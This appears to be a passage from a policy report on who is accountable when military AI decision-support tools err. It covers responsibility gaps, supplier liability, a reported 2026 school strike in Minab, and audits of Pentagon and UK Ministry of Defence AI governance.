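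The commander is responsible for how the unit uses the detector. US Army doctrine allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility, so a general whose staff approved the lorry park cannot shift responsibility for that decision to a major. Criminal liability is much narrower. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them, but this rule does not normally cover an honest mistake by a careful staff.

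The contractor answers to the government under the contract and is outside the chain of command. If a company engineer at the headquarters changes the detector's threshold, the commander answers for the effect on operations. But normally only the government's contracting officer can order the company to do its work differently.

This chain makes it clear who is accountable when the detector is used, but a commander may have to answer for a fault introduced years earlier in an office the commander has never dealt with.

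### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that with learning machines there may be nobody who can fairly take the blame. Andreas Matthias (2004) set out the problem in *The responsibility gap*, and Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. In outline, it has four premises:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled what led to it.
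2. The developers of a learning machine cannot foresee or control everything it does, because it gets its behaviour from examples or experience.
3. The people who use the machine cannot do so either.
4. A machine is not the kind of thing that anyone can meaningfully blame or punish.

Some of the harm a learning machine does is therefore nobody's fault. Sparrow adds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths of civilians, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own choices in battle but are not fully responsible for them.

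Neither philosopher was writing about decision support, where a person decides whether to act on the machine's output. Having a person in that role does not always close the responsibility gap. The commander in the British teaching case approved a strike but had no way of knowing that the system's data about civilians were wrong. By the first premise, it would be unfair to blame the commander for not knowing.

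#### Choosing to deploy

One reply is that deploying a machine is an act, and that people can foresee its likely results. The second and third premises are true of single errors but often false of error rates. The detector's tests showed that it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and a test of the analysts would have shown that even an alert one passes about ten of them, or 300 false launchers in a 30-day month, although nobody could have predicted that the detector would flag this particular lorry. A commander who lets those flags become targets without a second source can foresee that someone will bomb a lorry park, though not which one or when. Similarly, gunners cannot say exactly where a shell will land but know roughly how widely shells scatter.

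The reply is weaker where nobody knows the error rate. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the team never tested the detector in snow, because it could have run the test or forbidden the use. But a careful team may also meet a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed, such as a new civilian lorry that looks exactly like a launcher from above. In that case there may be nobody to blame. The gap in accountability is then real but much smaller than the argument implies, and it resembles the gap left by a mechanical failure after a proper inspection.

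#### Assigning duties in advance

Another reply is that someone can be held accountable for an error without being to blame for it. Navies commonly hold a captain accountable when a ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep and another officer was steering. Similarly, an organisation can decide before using the detector who will explain its errors, compensate the victims and put things right. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish the lack of anyone to blame from the lack of anyone who can explain to those affected or to the public what happened. Assigning duties can fill the second gap even when the first remains.

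A captain answers for errors outside their control, but accepts the command knowingly and can train the crew and refuse to sail. An officer who accepts responsibility for the detector on similar terms, having seen its test results and with the power to stop its use, has little reason to call that accountability unfair. The objection is much stronger if the officer has never seen a test report and learns only the following year that they were made the detector's owner.

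### Many hands

In most real cases, accountability is hard to assign because many people each contributed a little to the error. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials shape a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Small lapses can add up to a large failure. Suppose a false flag must pass three independent checks before it becomes a target, and each check is supposed to stop 90% of false flags. One in 1,000 would get through. If everyone is slightly careless and each check stops only 80%, eight in 1,000 get through. Each checker's lapse may not look serious, since it only doubles the share of false flags that checker lets through, but the three lapses together let through eight times as many as planned.

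Investigators under pressure to name someone may blame the person nearest the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", a term Boardman and McNeish borrowed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how operators took the blame for accidents involving complex automated systems, such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, although they had only limited control over what happened.

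The operator of an automated system can be convicted over an error to which their company also contributed, while the company faces no criminal penalty. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

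### Three causes of the same strike

Who should answer for the bombing of the lorry park depends on what caused it.

#### A mislabelled dataset

Suppose the detector flagged the lorry because a trainee had labelled similar lorries as launchers. The trainee caused the error but was doing the job as well as an untrained person could. The data log listed the trainee's labels as needing a second check, but nobody did one. The analyst was responsible for arranging it, and the assurer should have relabelled a sample. The approver is the most accountable, because they signed while the log entry was still open and showed that the others had not finished their checks.

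If the log had no such entry, the approver could not have known about the labels. The question of accountability would then pass to the analyst, who left the entry out, and to the assurer, who should have asked who did the labelling.

#### Use outside the stated domain

Now suppose the labels were sound, but a watch officer ran the detector on images of a snowy province in November without the new review that the assurance statement required for use after 31 October. The analyst, assurer and approver had done their work properly, and the watch officer caused the error. The commander is accountable for the unit's use of the detector and has to explain why the officer did not know of the limit or felt free to ignore it.

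The designers may still share some of the fault. The software could have rejected any image taken in November. If the team relied instead on a sentence near the end of a long document, it made the mistake easy to commit. The SRO should explain why the project accepted that design. If nobody had set up a way to pass such limits on to users, the RAISO should explain that too.

#### A hasty approval

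In the last version, the detector was operating within its limits and raised its usual number of false alarms, but the analyst accepted the flag on the lorry after glancing at it for a few seconds. The analyst is mostly at fault if they had enough time for the day's flags but slept through most of it. If headquarters had allowed only 33 seconds for each flag, the fault is mainly that of whoever set the schedule.

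An investigator needs records to tell these cases apart. For each flag, the system should store the detector version, when the analyst opened the tile, and when the analyst made the decision. The headquarters should keep the roster. Without these records, the investigator can be certain only that the analyst clicked "accept", and the analyst can be blamed for a failure they had little control over.

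Organisations can approve hastily too. BAE Systems prepared the safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the Nimrod, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off BAE's work without reading BAE's reports. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and had not told the ministry. He criticised both companies, the ministry and ten people by name. His inquiry took nearly two years, but it showed that an investigator with access to the documents can divide the fault among many people and organisations.

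### What suppliers are liable for

If a company built the detector and the drivers' families sued it in the United States, they would probably fail. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

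American suppliers also have a defence outside combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who had drowned in a crashed helicopter argued that its escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

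It is unclear how the first condition applies to a learned model. A specification might require the detector to find 95% of launchers in two provinces, but would not describe how the model should tell a launcher from a fuel lorry, because nobody can write that down. A court might decide that the government had never approved the feature that went wrong. The duty to warn is easier to apply, and it gives suppliers a reason to disclose known weaknesses.

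British courts have been somewhat more open to claims about decisions made away from the battlefield. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), some claimants blamed a lack of identification equipment and training for an incident in Iraq in which one British tank fired on another. The Supreme Court allowed the negligence claims to proceed because the law's protection for decisions in combat does not automatically cover earlier decisions about equipment and training. The case concerned the ministry's duties to its own soldiers, so it does not settle whether foreign civilians could sue a software supplier.

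Because the courts are of limited use, the contract matters more. It could require the supplier to guarantee its error rates within the stated domain, report faults that other customers find, keep the records an investigator would need, and let its engineers give evidence. A guarantee that covered only summer conditions would not help a ministry that used the detector in snow. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the delivery of safe and responsible AI a "shared endeavour" between itself and its suppliers, but that does not establish who pays when something goes wrong.

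Contract terms can also restrict what a customer does. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the American version of Maven, but the company forbade its use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Trump administration called the company's objections a "supply chain risk" and was replacing Claude in March. Anthropic sued. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a target list that a person approves, so such terms do little to settle who is accountable for a mistake on that list.

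### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media give higher figures. Some outlets report 168 deaths in total, while others report that 168 children and 14 adults died.

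Much of the evidence points to the United States. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval compound next to the school on the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security. Hurriyet Daily News reported that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. By then a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States at fault. According to Airwars, the US government had not officially admitted harming civilians as of June, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

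The missiles probably hit the building they were aimed at. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from an attack on the compound explained its destruction. People familiar with the strike likewise told the Washington Post that the building was on an American target list. One of them said the list described it as a factory.

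#### An old record

The school had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images show a wall between the two from 2015, separate entrances for the school by early 2016, and a school play area by 2017. Apparently nobody had updated the target record, so its information may have been about ten years out of date.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an organisation responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the organisation responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. The workload could have overwhelmed the staff. Iran's navy was also not a high priority for the DIA, which had focused on Iranian missiles and on countries such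 as China, according to the New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

CNN's sources say that senior officers bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and approved the strikes for the sake of "expediency". Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that this contributed directly to the attack on the school. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its own account. If the sources are right, the responsibility-gap argument does not fit this case, because the people who approved the strike could have foreseen the error and had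 the power to order a new check.

#### What part AI played

Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but nobody has shown publicly that a model mistook the school for a military building. According to the New York Times, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly. Former officials and others familiar with the operation instead blamed human mistakes. They told Semafor, according to Newser's summary, that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked the school or never entered it in the databases.

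AI may also have had no part in selecting the school. The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on one.

Even then, the software could have played a smaller part. Before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. If the old record went through Maven, the system could have passed on a false description with a precise location and a high rank, which might have made it look more reliable than it was. No public evidence shows that this happened. The software may also have allowed planners to prepare targets faster than analysts could check them. People who know the vetting process said the speed and scale of the campaign may have left older targets without a fresh review. But the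 speed may have come from the commanders' timetable as much as from the software, and hurried staff can approve an old record without any AI.

Suppose the launcher detector had correctly found no launchers at the site, but the headquarters had struck because a database still listed the building as an arms depot. Testing the model's accuracy would not have prevented this error, because the error was in the target record. A useful safeguard would have been a rule that an analyst must look at a new image before any target record more than, say, 90 days old could reach a commander.

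#### Who has answered for it

American forces normally require people to vet and approve each target, and legal advisers to review it. A three-star commander usually gives the approval, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. According to the Washington Post, it was still unclear in March who had approved the school as a target.

Michigan Public (2026) reported that the formal investigation was to interview everyone involved, from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The Pentagon sensibly gave it to a general from outside CENTCOM to make it independent. But after the general submitted a first version of the report in April, CENTCOM, whose own conduct was in question, kept it. Cohen reports that CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from the interviews, although it might have helped others avoid similar mistakes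 while the strikes continued.

By early July, the military had not ordered the last stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available intelligence on a strike. An American official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. CNN's sources suspected that the aim was to limit the damage. A year earlier, the same kind of assessment had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the director of the DIA later lost his job. Analysts who remember that may be less willing to report bad news.

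By July, more than 120 days after the strike on a school in Iran, there was still no final accounting, though an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. That month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026). About two dozen Democratic senators had asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the department was doing to prevent another strike like it. Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

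The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In March, Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the reported findings showed a violation "that cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Iranian cities of Minab and Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding, but prosecutors could eventually use its findings in international courts. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, and CENTCOM has denied responsibility for the strike on Lamerd.

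In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the 3 November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams. None of these accounts names anyone the military has disciplined or charged over the school.

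## What audits have found about compliance

While the Pentagon withheld its findings on the Minab strike, auditors published several reports on how defence organisations govern AI in general. These reports are the best public evidence on whether those organisations follow the rules.

An audit can examine whether an organisation has a rule, whether people follow it, or whether it works. Suppose a headquarters requires a second analyst to re-examine 100 of the launcher detector's flags every Friday. An auditor can confirm that the rule exists by reading the handbook, and can check whether people follow it by counting the Fridays with a logged review. To test whether the rule works, the auditor would have to plant known errors among the 100 flags and count how many the second analyst reports. If the second analyst can see the first one's verdicts and nearly always agrees with them, the headquarters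 could follow the rule every week and catch almost no errors. The officials who made England's school funding error had also followed a well-defined process.

Public audits of military AI have mostly examined whether rules exist, and sometimes whether people follow them. Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them is harder than reading a handbook, because it takes access, skill and weeks of work rather than an afternoon.

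### The GAO report of October 2026

The Department of Defense calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "responsible AI". The approach is based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets that the deputy secretary set out in a May 2021 memo. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of the approach, said the memo signalled what the department should do but was not a department instruction. Ignoring a tenet therefore does not necessarily break a binding rule, whereas British projects are bound by every "must" in JSP 936.

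The GAO reviewed the department's guidance and records, spoke to officials and surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each answered questions about one AI use, such as automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the GAO updated its summaries of the ten uses to March 2026. The survey collected officials' accounts of their projects and did not measure how well the models performed.

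Auditors cannot check models that no one has listed, and even the number of models is uncertain. Officials told the GAO that there were probably more than the 378 AI uses reported by February 2026. Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense does not have to.

#### Tasks, meetings and posts

In 2022 the department divided the work of putting Responsible AI into practice into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes. In April 2026 its own records listed 29 as unfinished, so it had completed 35, or 55%. Its targets were 76% by September 2025 and 84% by September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). To reach 84%, it needed to finish another 19 in under six months.

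The percentage gives easy and hard tasks equal weight. One of the first tasks the department completed was to have each component name or hire a Responsible AI lead, which is presumably easier than building a test tool. Bureaucracy Times also reports that the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, counted finished tasks but had no measure of how far Responsible AI had been put into practice, so completing all 64 tasks would show mainly that the rules and tools existed.

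The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's main working-level forum on the subject, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told the GAO that joint discussion would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn from others' practices while setting up its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again but has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, so the GAO warned that it could lapse again.

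Oliverio (2026) also reported, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has come under the official in charge of research and engineering.

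The CDAO writes guidance and the components carry it out, so the division is not expected to inspect every model. Even if its three people did nothing else, they would have less than two working days a year for each of the 378 uses. They also have to advise on test tools and help components that have little expertise.

#### The ten selected uses

| Subject | Answers | What they are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
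| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step | A start on making rules |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to | Rules on paper |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance | Rules on paper |
| Project requirements | Four said that none matched the tenets | Whether the tenets reached the project |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it to be continuous and three did not know | Plans |
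| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some and four had not | Whether anyone had looked and found something |

An office that has identified risks may be in better shape than one that has found none, since every model fails in some conditions. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring may partly reflect projects at an early stage, as Czyz pointed out, but a team should decide early how to monitor a model. If the launcher detector does not store its decision on every tile, nobody can later check whether it flagged a launcher that a patrol has found.

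The GAO says its sample cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had picked the ten cases at random, a result of three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all uses. The survey also closed five months before the department adopted its current AI strategy, so it provides little evidence about practice under that strategy.

In written answers reported by Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models provided too little information about their data and algorithms. A team building the launcher detector on a classified network could be willing to use the tools and still be unable to.

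#### Recommendations and reply

The GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. According to NPR, it had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The recommendations would make oversight more regular and better staffed, but neither would require the department to measure whether oversight reduces errors.

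The GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. In one of these, from 2023, the GAO asked for a timeline for fully defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. Until it finishes, it cannot say with much confidence how many more AI specialists it needs. Audits do sometimes lead to changes. After a 2022 GAO review, the department set up a yearly check on whether its AI strategy needs updating.

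### The inspector general's evaluation of 2024

The Pentagon's inspector general planned to examine both the CDAO's policies and the AI products it bought and built, but found the policies so incomplete that the evaluation covered only them. The resulting report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024), therefore shows whether rules existed, but not whether any model worked.

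The CDAO's charter, which defines its powers, was due on 1 June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the number of offices they had to consult and a shortage of staff to publish policies. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to four organisations that had merged into the CDAO, and the draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was responsible for parts of it.

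The CDAO disputed one criticism, saying that it already had guidance for carrying out the AI strategy and was following it, and it sent the inspector general a final version. The charter has since come into force, and the GAO cites it in the October 2026 report. The department has closed one gap in its rules, although this took longer than the 2022 organisation chart suggested.

### Thirteen AI purchases

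GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 AI purchases by four agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for an Army combat vehicle, and an Army project that provides AI infrastructure and testing. This sample cannot represent all purchases either, but contracts are more direct evidence of what people did than a survey about guidance.

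The department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new tools quickly. Without them, officials found that they could not hold companies to account for what they delivered each week. Officials have since written increasingly precise requirements into contracts, including measures of model performance. Maven's staff also gave several companies small contracts and tested their products before making larger commitments.

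All the agencies found AI hard to test. Officials at the US standards agency said no well-defined, universal tests exist, because AI services differ so much. A shortage of data scientists and engineers made it harder to write requirements and judge bids. A ministry with too few experts may therefore sign a contract without the test data, access or performance terms that its assurer will need later.

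In a civilian case resembling the launcher detector, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assessed damage to buildings from aerial pictures. Staff noticed that it had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not record their advice. FEMA then renewed its use of the supplier for another year, so colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA has since retired the model.

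None of the four agencies had a policy that required staff to collect such lessons. The audit gave examples of the harm that lacking one can cause, but it did not measure how often buyers repeat one another's mistakes. The GAO asked all four agencies to adopt a policy, and the Department of Defense agreed.

### Britain's assessment of itself

The British evidence is weaker in one respect, because the Ministry of Defence was reporting on itself. Its October 2025 report summarises the RAISOs' yearly statements and mentions no outside audit of the evidence behind them.

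The ministry describes its work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they were not yet using AI. Every statement listed a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant problem. Organisations also reported inconsistent contract terms and suppliers of uneven ability, and some lacked the knowledge to judge what they were buying. These admissions are fairly credible, since an organisation has little reason to invent weaknesses when it reports publicly on itself.

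Its favourable judgements deserve more caution. The ministry says the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but gives no figures for either. It also refers to recommendations without listing them, so outsiders cannot check whether it has carried them out. Most of the findings are about whether posts, training and procedures exist. The ministry does not say how many projects met the compulsory parts of JSP 936, or how many approvers sent a model back.

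### What no public audit measures

None of these audits reports the error rate of a model in service, how many wrong outputs human reviewers catch, how often teams halt a faulty system, or whether models whose teams follow the rules make fewer errors than others. That last comparison would be the most useful for deciding which rules to keep, because a detector can be well documented and still miss half the launchers.

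Secrecy explains part of the gap, because an enemy could use a detailed list of a detector's failures. But auditors with clearance could publish a summary without those details. For example, they might examine 20 systems and report that 14 had stayed within their approved error limits for a year, three had exceeded them, and three had too few records to tell. This would give Parliament or Congress some information about performance without revealing which systems had failed or in what conditions.

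### The dispute over speed

The Department of Defense's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. It sets new development timelines and aims to make the newest commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. It also calls for models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of staff and committee work that takes months or years, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

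The argument has some merit. Armed forces that wait for a better tool have to keep using a worse one, and an enemy may act in the meantime. Models also improve so quickly that one bought slowly can be out of date when it arrives. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told the GAO that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, by which time agencies are no longer buying anything innovative. But much of that delay comes from market research and contract approvals, which a department could shorten without reducing testing.

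Buying a tool quickly can also limit later testing. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps draft disaster plans. That contract did not let FEMA require the company to test, after the purchase, whether the tool worked well.

Critics of the Pentagon's approach worry most about losing the people who produce and question test evidence. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and functions that the law did not require. The office's current size and the cut's effect on its AI work are unclear.

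The cut left fewer people outside the services who can object to a weak test plan or an overly generous conclusion, although the services' own agencies still run operational tests. According to Defense One's (2026) account of another GAO review, the Pentagon as a whole had a net loss of just over 10% of its civilian staff and had no plans to assess the effect on productivity. That figure covers all kinds of work, so it does not show how many testers left.

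Cutting a testing team speeds up fielding only if the department also drops or shortens tests. If six systems each need a month of testing, two teams can finish all six in three months, but one team needs six months.

The Department of Defense has argued that responsible practice speeds up adoption because people are quicker to use a system they trust. The British Ministry of Defence says that clear rules have helped its teams proceed with more confidence. Both claims are plausible, but neither department has published a comparison of how long projects take with and without the checks.

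#### Fielding the launcher detector a month late

Suppose that without the detector, analysts spend their 20 hours a day on the most promising quarter of the tiles and report four of the ten launchers. If the detector worked as intended and the analysts were alert, they would report nine. A month's delay would then mean about 150 missed sightings. Some would be of the same vehicle on different days, but any of them might have given troops time to take cover.

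A reviewer therefore needs a good reason to ask for another month. Checking an untested province could justify the wait, but reformatting the assurance statement could not.

#### Fielding it a month early

If the detector works, fielding it a month early gains the same 150 sightings. But the team might skip a test that would have shown the detector finds only 30% of launchers in this province, because crews there use a new kind of net. Analysts who look only at its flags would then report fewer than three launchers a day instead of four, a loss of about 35 sightings over the month. On these figures, fielding early is the better choice unless the chance of such a fault is above about 80%. The strategy's argument is most convincing in cases like this, when the detector only helps analysts choose which tiles to open.

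The trade-off changes if flags lead to strikes. If the analyst and the second source are as weak as in the earlier example, 150 false launchers reach the target list in the month instead of one or two, and extra sightings do not make up for 150 possible attacks on lorry parks. The team skipped testing the analysts and tracing the sources, which would have revealed that weakness.

A convoy commander faces a different danger, because an untested detector can make the commander more confident while making the information worse. Before the detector arrives, the commander knows that nobody has searched three-quarters of the tiles. Afterwards, the map looks as though the detector has covered them all, even if it misses seven launchers in ten.

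The team will discover some faults in service, as supporters of speed can point out. If other sources confirm 20 launchers in the month, a detector that finds only 30% will typically have missed 14, and the team will know that something is badly wrong. Smaller faults are harder to detect. Even if the detector flagged all 20, the team could claim only about 86% sensitivity at 95% confidence, whereas flagging all 59 launchers in a planned test would support a claim of 95%. The launchers could also have fired before the team learned of a fault from them.

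The headquarters could get most of the benefit of early fielding by restricting how the detector is used instead of delaying it. For the first month, analysts could use the flags to choose tiles, while the commander barred strikes and convoy decisions that relied on the flags. Reviewing the flags takes about five and a half hours a day, so the analysts could spend the other 14 or so hours on their old search, and even a poor detector would do little damage. But this depends on testers finishing their work during that month. If they are busy with five other systems, the commander will have to keep the limits longer or lift them without the test results.
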